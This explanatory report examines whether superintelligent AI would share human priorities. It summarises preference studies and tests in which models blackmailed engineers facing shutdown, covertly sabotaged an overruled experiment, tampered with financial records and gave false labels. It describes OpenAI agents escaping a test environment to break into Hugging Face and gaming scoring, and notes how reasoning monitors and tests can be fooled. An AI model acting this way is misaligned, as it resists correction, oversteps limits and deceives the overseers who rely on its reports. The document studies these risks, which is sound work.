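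### Would machines want a cool planet?

*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) considers three ways in which intelligence might make a machine behave well. The machine might find good behaviour useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. The paper judges all three insufficient or unlikely to come about without deliberate design. The first is the least demanding, because it requires only that people and machines have some interests in common.

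James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that life on Earth regulates its own environment, thought that superintelligent machines would share people's very strong interest in a cool Earth. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings far cleverer than people would soon appear, and he expected them to keep the peace with us because of this shared need. The sun is slowly getting hotter, and living things help to keep the planet cool, partly by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Electronics can stand more heat than people can, but Lovelock thought that a planet with oceans would become too corrosive even for machines if it got hotter than about 50°C.

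The average temperature of the Earth's surface is about 15°C. A rise of 10°C would be a disaster for people but would still leave the planet far below Lovelock's limit. A machine might also prefer a much colder world, because computers are easier to cool in cold air. In the last ice age, when ice sheets covered most of Canada, the Earth was only about 6°C colder than in recent centuries. People and machines would therefore have a real but very loose common interest in the Earth's temperature, and the degree or two of warming now debated in climate policy falls within the range that would suit the machines.

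A superintelligent machine could share humans' interest in a cool planet without caring about their welfare. Forests and plankton take up carbon dioxide, while people add it by burning coal. A machine that followed Lovelock's reasoning would therefore have grounds to protect the plankton and might regard people as the problem. It might also stop needing plankton if it could cool the planet more reliably with mirrors in space.

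Humans and a superintelligent machine would have little common ground on crime, because human law defines it. Blasphemy is a serious crime in Pakistan but legal in France, and a machine would have no stake in which country is right. It might want to stop thefts of its own equipment, and perhaps riots that kept its suppliers from working, but it would have no such reason to care about a man who beats his wife. It might even use some crimes, such as bribery, to get what it wanted.

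### When would a machine trade instead of stealing?

A powerful machine that wanted something people own could buy it or take it. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks which it would choose. He grants the pessimists most of their assumptions. His machine gives no weight to human welfare, and its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc. He then makes the zinc's owners weaker and weaker.

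| People's situation | What the machine does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish the machine | Trades | Punishing a theft costs people less than putting up with it |
| People can't punish it, but can move to a rival machine's territory | Takes a little from them regularly | The machine is patient |
| People can't leave | Taxes them | The machine is patient |
| The machine has only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance for zinc | People refuse to produce a surplus without payment, and the machine is fairly patient |

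Taxation is the most important case, since a machine stronger than every government and every rival is what people usually fear. Thompson's reasoning comes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. A bandit who is passing through will take a village's seed corn, while one who means to stay and rule will leave enough for the next harvest. Let *S* be what the machine gets by taking everything in the first year, *s* what it gets each year after that from people with little left, and *T* what it could collect in tax every year. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. It will prefer to tax if

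δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose taking everything yields 100 units of zinc in the first year and 5 a year afterwards, while a tax yields 30 a year. The machine will tax people if its discount factor δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that designers who make AI short-sighted to keep it safe may make it more dangerous.

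The last row of the table depends on the fact that nobody can steal unmined zinc. If miners dig up only what they need for themselves, a thief gains almost nothing, and a fairly patient machine will pay them in advance to dig more. People then do better than under a tax, provided they can all hold out for payment and the machine can neither mine the zinc itself nor force them to work.

Thompson applies the same reasoning to pollution. A patient machine that lived off human work would keep its pollution at a sustainable level, because sick or starving people produce less. It would therefore have an interest in the climate, but only so far as the climate affected its income.

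The model works only if people are worth more to the machine alive and working than the land, energy and materials they use. Thompson assumes this by making *T* larger than *s*. If the machine could get 40 units a year by covering the farms with solar panels and robots, δ would have to be at least 70/60 to save the farmers. That is impossible because δ cannot exceed 1, however patient the machine is.

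Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, a machine that was better than people at everything might still leave mining to them and spend its own time on harder problems. Both sides can gain from such trade, but the principle doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960. There was still work that horses could do, but a tractor did most of it for less than the cost of feeding them.

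Patience would also make a machine willing to do more to stop people from ever building anything again, because they might build a rival. A machine that discounts the future by only 1 per cent a year would value a tax of 30 units a year at 3,000 units in total. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that free people would build a rival that took all its income, that value would fall to about 1,000.

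Thompson claims only that catastrophe is not inevitable, and within his assumptions he is right. But several of his better outcomes are grim. He accepts that the machine might enslave people, and argues that it would then give them food, healthcare and education if that made them more productive. If people permanently lost control of their future in this way, it would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, even if they were well fed.

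### Whose priorities?

Building a machine that shares human priorities would therefore be safer than relying on it to find people useful. But people's priorities conflict. Suppose a hospital can afford to save either one 20-year-old, who would live another 60 years, or ten 80-year-olds, who would each live another 5. A rule of saving the most years of life favours the 20-year-old, by 60 years to 50, while a rule of saving the most lives favours the ten 80-year-olds. Doctors, voters and philosophers have argued about such choices for decades, and a machine that allocated the money would have to follow one of these rules or some compromise that many of them would reject.

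People also fall short of their own standards. Many who call climate change urgent still fly abroad on holiday, and many drivers who disapprove of speeding do it when they are late. A machine could therefore learn different priorities from what people say and what they do. Neither is always the better guide. A smoker who buys cigarettes every day may sincerely want to quit, while someone who praises opera may have no wish to attend one.

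Price and Vold, two philosophers at Cambridge, conclude that machines ought to behave better than we do. "Humans are far from reliably human-friendly", they write, and a powerful machine that copied us would copy our indifference to strangers and our cruelty to animals. They see two difficulties. One is that someone has to tell the machine what to aim for, although people are confused about their ideals and these differ between communities. The other is that if the machine succeeds, people may lose some of their freedom to decide how to live, and end up in what they call "a well-curated moral zoo".

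Human disagreement about priorities is less of an obstacle to preventing extinction than to solving climate change or crime. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, so a machine that had only the few priorities nearly everyone shares would still avoid causing extinction. But those priorities would not determine how much to spend on sea walls or whether to legalise cannabis.

Price and Vold point out that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as when countries banned slavery and child labour. But people won those reforms by arguing with one another, and they could repeal a reform that turned out badly, as Americans did with Prohibition after 13 years. If a superintelligent machine decided what to forbid, people could correct its mistakes only as long as it let them.

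## What do present AI systems show about machine priorities?

Present AI systems rank outcomes quite consistently when researchers ask them to, but the rankings often have little effect on what the systems do. In tests and in several real break-ins, they have also gone past limits people had set, usually to finish a task. Some people see the break-ins as early signs of machines that put a goal above such limits, while others blame ordinary carelessness at the companies that ran the tests.

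### Forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences in 23 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave each model two descriptions at a time and required it to answer A or B. They presented pairs in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

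From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model favours it. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so they treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the first mean is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick outcome 1 about 84 per cent of the time. Preferences count as coherent if one set of such numbers fits all the model's choices well.

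Larger models had more coherent preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea has circular preferences. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent.

The fitted numbers implied that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were more opposed to having their values changed, but also more averse to gaining power by force.

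The exchange rate between lives comes from questions that forced GPT-4o to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared 11 of the same countries using two rating scales, one of which included "No preference". GPT-4o ranked some countries above others on the scale without that option, but chose "No preference" for every pair when it was available. A model that has to choose may pick the same option every time without valuing it more. But developers may have trained the model to give the neutral answer, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-4o values everyone equally.

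A better test is whether a preference changes what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) estimated how strongly seven models preferred various outcomes, and correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices they had held back for testing. They then had the models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a text won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked high or low, such as saving lives in a particular country. Other AI models judged the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake. Texts written for the favoured outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, about what would be expected by chance.

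The models could have done better, since the texts they wrote when the instructions stressed the importance of performing well beat the ordinary ones 77 per cent of the time. They also wrote worse when the prize was something harmful, and those texts won only about 40 per cent of comparisons with texts written for no prize. So some values do affect a model's work, probably ones that its developers trained into it on purpose, but the ranking of nationalities seems to affect only its answers to the questionnaire.

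Preferences about the work itself may have more effect. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them start on the one they chose. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was dull, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. On the paper's scale, a model would choose an otherwise similar question instead about six times in seven. An AI adviser with this habit could harm people by steering them away from bad news.

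The models' favourite questions are harder to interpret. The researchers wrote them to match what models produce when free to write anything, so choosing one may show only that a model tends to produce its most typical output, which is a weak form of preference.

### Goals that conflict with instructions

In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional situations, such as one in which engineers were about to shut the model down. Some models blackmailed the engineers. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

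Some kinds of training reduced misconduct much more than others. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on examples of good behaviour in situations very like the tests, but misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the values and reasons behind the good behaviour, it fell to 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma worked equally well, though these were quite unlike the tests. Anthropic now thinks that the blackmail came mostly from a model's initial training, and that its later safety training, designed for chatbots, did too little to discourage it.

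An AI system can get a perfect score on one test and still behave badly elsewhere. After training on scenarios similar to a blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations. Anthropic says its audits can't yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in AI models. In one simulation, an AI working for a laboratory had objected to an experiment because the experiment might remove another model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project leader had overruled the objection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered covertly, although all 11 sometimes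 stopped or changed the work openly without permission. With only 20 runs, a model that never interfered covertly might still do so up to 16 per cent of the time.

In another simulation, a company's founder wanted help hiding a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

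The Claude models did worst when they had to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused on moral grounds to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, so the accurate label was that it hadn't followed them. When told that an accurate label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label 86 per cent of the time. When the false label would have that kind of consequence instead, it did so 17 per cent of the time. A stricter definition of following instructions cut the 86 per cent figure to 7 per cent, mostly because the model declined to give a label.

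Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank companies. They deliberately searched for failures, adjusted the scenarios to particular models, and chose marking examples on subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important. But the marking result is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, because the model's answer changed with the consequences even though the text and the correct label stayed the same.

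### Virtue or obedience?

In the laboratory and the marking exercise, models broke the rules for what looked like moral reasons. The fraud simulation suggests a drawback to building machines that simply obey, even though that might seem safer. *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) directly compares machines that obey with machines that act on moral reasons.

The researchers wrote three "constitutions", or lists of principles. One followed Aristotle's account of how a rational being flourishes, stressing excellence, honesty and self-worth. Another followed his account of the "natural slave", whose purposes come from a master. The third described a generally helpful and harmless assistant. An AI model revised sample answers to fit each constitution, and the researchers trained other models on the revised answers.

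Researchers measured existential risk partly with 779 statements, such as the claim that the best way to achieve one's goals is to gain as much power as possible. A model scored as risky if it endorsed statements like that one. The researchers also put some models in simulated workplaces where somebody wanted to reduce the models' authority or replace them. Separate tests measured whether the models would help with harmful requests, including ones involving weapons or harassment.

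The virtuous models scored as the greatest existential risk and the subordinate ones as the smallest. But the subordinate models were more willing to help with harmful requests, while the virtuous models were about as safe as the general assistant. This makes sense, because a model that defers to people will also defer to some who want to do harm. The pattern appeared in a small model and in much larger ones.

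The paper adds that if AI systems can have well-being, training them to be subordinate could harm it. On an Aristotelian view, a rational being needs projects of its own and protection from arbitrary interference. The experiments didn't measure well-being, so this part of the trade-off depends on the philosophical argument. Someone who thinks well-being consists of pleasure could reply that a machine might enjoy serving.

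The paper's title claims too much, because the risk score counts a wish to become more creative and a willingness to defend one's opinions as dangerous. In one workplace test, a model was counted as acting against a decision if it blackmailed a manager, but also if it argued or asked for the decision to be reconsidered. An employee who asks a manager to reconsider doesn't threaten the company. Del Pinal and colleagues accept that their score doesn't measure a machine's ultimate goals or how it would treat people.

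Developers can also try something between these extremes: a machine that openly refuses a wicked order but doesn't sabotage the person who gave it. OpenAI and Anthropic already ask for roughly this in the rules they publish for their models, although Lynch and colleagues found models that didn't reliably do either.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform has more than 18 million software developers as users. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a long series of actions with little supervision. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a collection of 869 cybersecurity scenarios (Newport, 2026, *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?*).

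Some of the tasks given to the AI agents were effectively impossible to complete as intended, according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to communicate, divided up the work and reached the internet. Some tried to interfere with the scoring, and others looked for ways to conceal what they were doing.

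Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, pieced together the dates, largely from OpenAI's own disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff advise that the test need not stop |
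| 5–7 July | Another alert reveals a takeover of an internal tool; OpenAI makes partial repairs and resumes the test |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents take part in the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirms that its own models were involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds a last copy still running |

About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board. About 500 of them therefore took no part in the break-in, but they may not have had a reason or chance to.

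In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. By early November, outside researchers and other companies had revealed at least a dozen further security incidents involving OpenAI, by Nguyen and colleagues' count. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most reruns.

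Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked because they believed they were in a simulation, but later judged that claim too strong. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. In reruns, though, it kept attacking even when researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning combined with recklessness. It found no sign that the model had a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

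A model that rarely behaves badly overall can still do so most of the time in certain situations. Anthropic's original search covered about 141,000 test records in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found six runs with a break-in, or one in 23,500. But when the company recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 case, that model was willing to do something severely harmful in roughly 80 per cent of runs.

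Some evidence about newer models is encouraging. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30 per cent of the recreated runs, and biased reasoning has generally become less common in successive Claude models. These results come from Anthropic, which sells the models. Its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, had described milder forms of both faults, but its pre-release tests did not reveal anything as serious as the Mythos 5 break-in. METR, an independent research group, has agreed to investigate all four incidents and will be able to interview staff.

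### Rogue machines or careless companies?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. On this reading, the agents put success at a task above a limit they had recognised. *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), a Korea Times column by the economist Daron Acemoglu, quotes reasoning attributed to the agents. In that reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents also sought internet access and shared what they found. Instrumental convergence would roughly predict this, since both are useful for many goals.

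Hattiangadi and colleagues reject the word "rogue" because they say the agents have no intentions and so can't disobey anyone. They call the behavior reward hacking, which means performing a task in a way the designers didn't intend. Even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can do that. They place full responsibility on OpenAI, which trained its models to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with inadequate supervision.

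Nguyen and colleagues agree, and worry about the legal consequences of describing the machine as the culprit. If investigators focus on why a model behaved as it did, they may help the company present an avoidable failure as a mysterious accident. The timeline supports this concern, since OpenAI had three clear warnings before the break-in and let the test continue each time. Acemoglu also sees no compelling evidence that better-trained and better-monitored models would escape human control. He blames training that rewards narrow measures of success, which can teach a model to cheat.

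Hattiangadi and colleagues are right about responsibility, but that doesn't settle how dangerous the systems are. A man who lets an aggressive dog off its lead is to blame when it bites someone, but the next person to meet the dog still needs to know that it bites. Hattiangadi and colleagues say that OpenAI should have known its models would probably behave in undesirable ways. If so, the behaviour was predictable, and even without intentions, a more capable system with the same tendency could do more harm than a cheating Roomba, which is harmless mainly because it can do so little.

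The "warning shot" reading can also overstate the evidence. An agent's written reasoning can't simply be taken at face value, as Anthropic learned when it did so with Mythos 5's statements about a simulation. Both companies had also given their models hacking exercises, and Anthropic had turned off the usual cyber safeguards, so the models' behavior is poor evidence of how often they would attack anyone in ordinary use.

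### From present systems to a superintelligence

AI systems can identify a limit and still not respect it. Some Claude models acknowledged that an AI had refused its instructions, then labelled it as obedient. This supports Dung's point that a machine could reason well about ethics without acting on its conclusions. Greater intelligence alone might not make it do so, although Anthropic's success against blackmail suggests that training sometimes can.

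The trends are mixed. As models became more capable, their preferences grew more coherent and they became less willing to have their values changed, but most also became more averse to coercion. Mythos 5 behaved worse than earlier models in Anthropic's tests, and its successor behaved better. Nobody can use these trends to predict a superintelligence's priorities with much confidence, particularly if engineers build it differently.

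The real break-ins also provide little evidence that machines will seek power over humanity. Anthropic's models stayed within their assigned task, and OpenAI's agents seem to have been trying to pass their test. This fits Thorstad's doubts about extreme misalignment. But a system with a few hours or weeks to solve an exercise has little use for lasting power. Such power might be more useful in a project that takes decades, which present tests don't cover.

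Good test results will become less reassuring if machines get better at recognising tests. In 12 of its 20 laboratory runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. Suppose a new system is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and a safe system always passes. If a dangerous system would pass 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the system is dangerous from 50 to 9 per cent. If recognising the test lets a dangerous system pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 47 per cent.

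Instead of testing a system beforehand, people can monitor it while it works. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in its break-ins. But another type of monitor, which looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the surroundings were simulated and nobody was being harmed. A superintelligence could be far more persuasive than Mythos 5, and any monitor that people trusted to watch it might well be less intelligent.

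## Could an order to solve climate change or crime end in catastrophe?

An order to solve climate change or crime could end in catastrophe if a very capable machine followed it too literally, or if training had given the machine a goal slightly different from the one intended. The first danger is better known but now less likely, because today's language models usually interpret instructions as intended. Faulty training remains a serious worry. Researchers have proposed several designs that would keep much of the benefit without the danger, though most are slower or less convenient than a machine that does the job directly.

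### Wiener's warning

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that anyone who uses a machine they can't efficiently interfere with once it has started "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is what they really desire.

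A draughts program of the time learned to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener expected armies to use learning machines too. These would have to practise on war games, because humanity would not survive enough real nuclear wars for them to learn from. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might use a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country.

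Wiener's warning applies when a machine has a bad purpose and people can't step in. In another of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who finds out six months too late that he should have stopped production. The owner had an off switch but didn't know he needed to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient with healthy muscles can't stand up because he can't sense the position of his body. People could therefore make such machines safer by giving them better purposes or by keeping the ability to notice trouble and intervene.

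### Removing the people

Stuart Russell applied the warning to climate change in a 2019 *New York Times* essay. He imagined a climate-control system that is ordered to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level and decides to reduce the human population to zero. In Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he explained that the carbon dioxide comes from human economic activity, so the simplest remedy is to get rid of the humans. If someone adds that the machine mustn't kill anybody, it instead spends decades persuading people on social media that having children is immoral, and humanity dies out.

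Removing people wouldn't be enough to carry out Russell's order. If everyone vanished tomorrow, emissions from fuel would stop, but the carbon dioxide concentration would stay well above its preindustrial level for thousands of years. It is now nearly 430 parts per million, compared with about 280 before industry, an excess of nearly 1,200 billion tonnes. Extracting that excess would take more than four times the electricity the world uses in a year, even with the least energy that physics allows, and the oceans would release more gas as the level fell. The machine would therefore need land and power stations as well as an end to emissions. This makes the case more worrying, because people would be competing with it for the land and the power stations.

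The Kaya identity, which the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya devised, shows where the alternatives lie:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × emissions per unit of energy

With round numbers for the world today, that is 8 billion people × $13,000 per person × 6 megajoules per dollar × 0.06 kilograms of CO2 per megajoule, or about 37 billion tonnes a year. Halving any of the four factors halves emissions if the others stay the same, and cutting any of them to zero eliminates emissions. Climate policy aims mainly at the last factor, by replacing coal and gas with cleaner power. But a machine whose only goal was lower emissions would have no reason to prefer cleaner power to halving the population.

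Its owners could add rules. The first two rows below are Russell's, and the rest follow from the formula.

| Order | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions to zero | Nothing | Killing everyone |
| … without killing anyone | Killing | Persuading people to have no children |
| … and keep the birth rate up | Extinction by persuasion | Shutting down the economy |
| … and keep average income up | General poverty | Closing farms and factories while a few people grow rich from trading shares |
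| … and change only the energy supply | Interfering with population or income | Flooding inhabited valleys for dams |

Each rule does some good, since the dams are far better than extinction. But the owners can forbid only the solutions they have thought of, and a superintelligent machine would be good at finding others.

Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. Suppose an island has 100 hectares of land, and each hectare of trees absorbs 10 tonnes of CO2 a year. A machine told to absorb as much as possible will plant trees on all 100 and leave no land for food. If the islanders require at least 40 hectares of crops, it will leave exactly 40, because each extra hectare would reduce absorption by 10 tonnes a year. If they turn out to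 need 45, they will go hungry.

Better wording doesn't remove this tendency. *Edge instantiation*, an online article, gives the example of a machine that must produce as many smiles as possible and so makes the tiniest smiling faces it can. A solution picked at random from everything that counts as a smile might have been harmless, but the highest-scoring solutions tend to lie at the edges of that set, far from the examples people had in mind.

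Asking for less would help, but the order could still be dangerous. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that Russell's claim is less obvious when a machine need only bring the variables to plausible values. If the islanders asked for 300 tonnes a year, 30 hectares of trees would be enough, and the machine could leave the rest alone. Variance minimisation here means making the result as certain as possible. To do that, a machine might plant spare trees, fence them off and keep the islanders out in case they started a fire.

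### Abolishing the records

Crime offers a machine even easier ways to cheat, because the usual measure depends on what victims and police do after the offence:

recorded crime = offences × share reported × share recorded

Suppose a city has 100,000 offences a year, victims report half of them, and police record 80 per cent of the reports. The official figure is 40,000. A machine could halve that figure by preventing 50,000 offences, by frightening victims until they report only a quarter of offences, or by getting the police to record only 40 per cent of reports. Police forces have already lowered their figures by under-recording. In 2014 inspectors found that forces in England and Wales were failing to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them.

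Such a target can also penalise policies that reduce crime. If better policing cut offences to 80,000 and built enough trust that victims reported 70 per cent of them, recorded crime would rise to 44,800. A machine ordered to lower the official figure would then have a reason to avoid better policing, even though it made people safer.

The city could use a survey of victims instead, so that hiding reports wouldn't help. The machine could still keep everyone under curfew, or lock up every young man, since young men commit a large share of violent crime. If a rule stopped it from detaining innocent people, it could still lobby to repeal laws, and if another rule prohibited that, it could still use the constant surveillance described earlier. Human extinction would also reduce crime to zero by any measure.

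### Wouldn't it know what we meant?

A machine intelligent enough to wipe out humanity would surely understand that nobody wanted that. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how people and machines form concepts, goes further in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019). She doubts that a machine could have general intelligence and still lack common sense. In her view, human intelligence is a tightly integrated system in which emotions and even biases may be essential. She expects that a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals, and the values and social judgement to temper them, by being embedded in human society. She says she believes this but can't prove it.

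Russell replied in the Preposterous Universe interview that nothing connects rational decision-making with being good to humans in particular. He asked why the machine wouldn't choose to benefit Antarctic krill, which greatly outnumber us. This is effective against the idea that any intelligence would serve people, but it rather misses Mitchell's point, because she expects the machine to absorb its values from human culture.

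A better reply is Dung's point that a machine could understand human values and still not act on them. A tax adviser may know exactly what a law was for and use that knowledge to get round it. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* mentions that the inventor Danny Hillis compared uncontrollable AI to fossil-fuel companies that maximise profit at the expense of humanity's future. The people who run those companies have common sense and know that hardly anyone wants a hotter planet. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine could also know what people want and pursue a conflicting goal.

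The comparison with oil companies also gives some hope. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, and the industry's managers couldn't prevent it, so Russell was too gloomy when he said in the interview that "we are unable to stop" the fossil-fuel industry. A superintelligent machine might be much harder to overrule, though.

Evidence since 2019 has partly supported Mitchell. Her estimate that general AI was many decades away, if not centuries, now looks far too long. But the systems that have come closest to general AI learned a great deal of common sense from human writing. A leading chatbot given Russell's order would almost certainly talk about solar power and forests. The prediction that a machine would kill everyone because it misunderstood a sentence therefore looks wrong for present technology.

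Mitchell also suspects that superintelligence without human limitations may be a myth. She cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who guessed in 1979 that a thinking computer might be unable to add fast, because its conscious thoughts would have no access to its own circuits. He was partly right, since language models often get long sums wrong without outside software. But a model can pass the sum to a calculator program and get the answer at once, so a machine with some human weaknesses could still have most of a computer's advantages.

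### From wording to training

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, engineers write down an objective and the machine maximises it. Users of a language model instead give orders in ordinary words, and how the model acts on them depends on habits it learned in training. Wiener saw danger in the purpose people put into a machine, and that danger now lies largely in what developers reward during training.

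Suppose engineers train a system to cut emissions from 100 simulated factories and score it by sensor readings. In 99 factories, the only way to lower the reading is to burn less fuel. In the other one, moving the sensor also works and costs less. A system that has learned to lower readings will do as well in the 99 factories as one that has learned to cut emissions, and better in the other one. Training will therefore slightly favour the wrong goal. Rewording the order won't help, because the system may understand the order and still aim to lower readings.

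Researchers have seen reward hacking in present systems that works in a similar way. Faked readings alone would not cause extinction. The machine would also need enough power to resist correction and a reason to use it, such as people threatening to inspect the sensors. It seems more likely that governments would believe the readings and relax while the planet kept warming.

Training can also teach a system to aim to cut real emissions, particularly if the scorers check for tampering. But scorers can penalise only the cheating they detect. If they catch it nine times in ten, the system may learn either to stop cheating or to cheat in the way they miss.

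### Machines that ask first

Russell's own remedy is to stop giving machines a fixed objective. The machine's only aim would be to satisfy human preferences, and it would start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes this mathematically as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot act together but only the person knows the reward function, which gives every outcome a score. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates those probabilities as it watches the person choose, command or object.

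In the NZ Herald interview *Artificial intelligence*, Russell says a machine of this kind would ask people before using up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen to make the oceans less acidic. In his example, a machine that doesn't ask suffocates everyone. That is an exaggeration, because sea-level air with a quarter less oxygen would be like the air at about 2,400 metres, and millions of people live higher than that. Still, everyone would want to be asked, and people in high-altitude cities such as La Paz would be in serious trouble.

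The same uncertainty gives the machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. Let *U* be the unknown value to people of a plan it is considering. Going ahead is worth the average of *U*, and switching itself off is worth 0. Suppose it instead proposes the plan to a person who will approve it if *U* is positive and otherwise switch the machine off. That is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than either alternative. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published this result in 2017 as *The Off-Switch Game*.

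Real people make mistakes, and their mistakes matter more as the machine becomes more confident. Suppose a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −20, and a person misjudges both kinds equally often.

| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Value of going ahead | Value of asking someone who never errs | Human error rate above which asking doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
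| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that is 99 per cent sure will overrule anyone who errs more than 2 per cent of the time, which is disastrous unless its confidence is justified. In his 2016 Scientific American essay *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell wrote that the robot has a "positive incentive" to keep its off switch intact. In later papers he called the incentive "non-negative", which is more accurate because it can be zero.

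In assistance games, the machine must also infer what people want from their behaviour, which is often foolish. Russell gives the example of a chess player who blunders and loses. A naive machine might conclude that the player wanted to lose. Preferences also change, and the machine could deliberately change them to make them easier to satisfy. After a successful campaign against having children, for example, people would sincerely want none. A machine that served these new preferences would still be meeting its objective as humanity died out, unless its designers had made it give weight to what people wanted before the campaign.

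The design would make the machine somewhat slower and more cautious. Russell expects an assistance machine to be "minimally invasive", avoiding changes to anything whose value it doesn't know. This would be useful in a household robot but awkward in a machine meant to rebuild the world's energy system, since almost any large plan would harm somebody. Developers would also have to rebuild much of AI without assuming a known objective. Customers might not want a machine that keeps asking questions, and Russell fears that people will choose systems that are "just a little more helpful" than is good for them.

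### Predictors without goals

Yoshua Bengio would remove the goals altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero that year to develop the idea.

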